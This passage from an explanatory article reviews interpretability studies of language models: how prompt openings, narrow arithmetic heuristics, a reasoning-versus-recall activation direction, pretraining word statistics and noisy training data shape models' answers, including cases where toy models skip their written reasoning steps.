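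The same method worked on an instruction. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, accuracy with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%. The edited model scored 15% with "Think step by step". An instruction that seems to work because of its meaning may therefore work partly because of the kind of text that usually follows it.

This is strong causal evidence, and the researchers repeated similar edits on a 3-billion-parameter model. Longer answers don't explain the gains, since some other openings produced answers about twice as long but scored worse than using no opening. However, the effect may be unusually strong in models trained on many synthetic reasoning examples with similar openings. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

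In the researchers' own training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability that Olmo would open a response with "Okay" from 14% to 65%. Some of the improvement on maths may therefore come from starting a useful kind of response more often, rather than from learning new methods.

### Arithmetic from narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes language models' arithmetic to what its subtitle calls a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a narrow rule that raises the scores of some possible answers. A simplified version for 27 + 62 needs only two:

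- A number in the 20s plus one in the 60s raises the scores of answers from 80 to 98.
- Last digits of 7 and 2 raise the scores of answers that end in 9.

Only 89 gets support from both rules, so the model outputs 89 without adding the columns or checking for a carry. One real neuron in the paper most strongly promotes the outputs "5", "005" and "05", and the paper classifies it partly as a rule for answers between 4 and 6. Knowing which outputs a neuron promotes doesn't show that the model needs it for a particular sum. Researchers can test that by switching the neuron off and checking whether the model does worse on the matching sums.

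A collection of rules like these differs from both a memorised table of sums and the method taught in school. It would also explain why a model can add almost perfectly in base 10 but poorly in base 9. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, but both rules still favour 89. It is not known whether such rules cause GPT-4's errors in other bases.

### A direction between recall and reasoning

If a network contains both remembered answers and general methods, something must affect which of them it uses. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question in a broad exam needed, then added questions from maths and factual benchmarks. For each type of question, they averaged the model's internal activations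 at the last token before the answer and took the difference:

r = mean activation (reasoning) − mean activation (recall)

Questions that GPT-4o rated as needing more reasoning lay further along this direction, with rank correlations of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. To test whether the direction has a causal effect, the researchers added a multiple of r to the activations while the model was answering, shifting them towards reasoning for reasoning questions and towards recall for factual questions. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, rising from 29.2% to 44.7% on the exam's reasoning questions. Gains on GSM8K were between 0.8 and 4.1 points. Two of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark did not improve.

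The steering shows that the direction affects accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that the direction switches the model between recall and reasoning, because the two sets of questions also differ in subject and style. Hong and colleagues reduce this concern by showing that the same direction separates questions across formats, subjects and languages. But they chose which way to steer according to the type of question, so the result doesn't show that a model could correct its own choice.

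They also pushed the models towards recall on maths problems. This lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K questions, than on GSM8K itself. They suggest that the models had memorised some GSM8K questions and could still answer them from memory. That is plausible, but GSM-Symbolic also has larger numbers, so any disturbance to the models may lower accuracy more there.

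### Word statistics during training

Simple statistical rules also describe much of what a language model learns in pretraining. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared over 1,400 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested how well three quantities predicted the probability a model gave to a word: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context.

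At every size, the models first relied increasingly on word frequency, then shifted towards five-word sequences, and finally settled into a more stable mixture. At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. After the earliest steps of training, the quantities always explained at least half of the variation.

Larger models moved further away from relying on single-word frequency, the simplest rule, but even they gave common words more probability than the five-word sequences justified. The study is correlational. Matching word statistics also isn't necessarily a fault, since a common continuation is often the right one. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may require any model to go through these phases before it learns more abstract patterns.

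### Skipping the written steps

A model that writes out a calculation may not use it to reach the answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how this happens by training very small transformers, with three or five layers, on chains such as:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. The researchers added random errors to some prompts and some intermediate steps. They then replaced the first number in the model's own intermediate step with a random one. If the answer changed to match, the model was using the step.

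Models trained on data with few errors predicted the answer from the step. In clean data, the prompt would also have been enough, but using it takes two operations, while using the step takes one. The researchers therefore attribute the choice to a preference for simpler rules. When they made the prompt harder, models kept using the step even when it contained more errors.

When 1% of prompts and 10% of intermediate steps contained errors, a three-layer model first used the step and reached about 90% accuracy. With more training, it began to calculate the answer directly from the prompt, which was more reliable, and reached about 99%. A five-layer model made this change sooner. Because the researchers controlled the error rates, the experiment shows that noisy steps can cause a model to skip them, at least in toy models.

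They also claim that shortcuts encourage models to skip steps. A second task uses a calculation modulo 38 that ends with multiplication by a number c. They treat c = 0, 2 or 19 as a shortcut because these values make an answer of 0 more likely. On these prompts, the models' answers depended less on the middle step.

However, a model that followed every step would produce a similar pattern. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the middle step contains, and if c is 19, half of all random replacements for that step leave the answer unchanged. A model that followed every step would therefore keep its answer about 52% of the time on the shortcut prompts, if the three values of c were equally common, and about 8% of the time on all prompts. The other measure, how often a wrong step is followed by a correct answer, has the same problem. A fairer test would use a cue that predicts the answer in training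 while the result still depends on the middle step.
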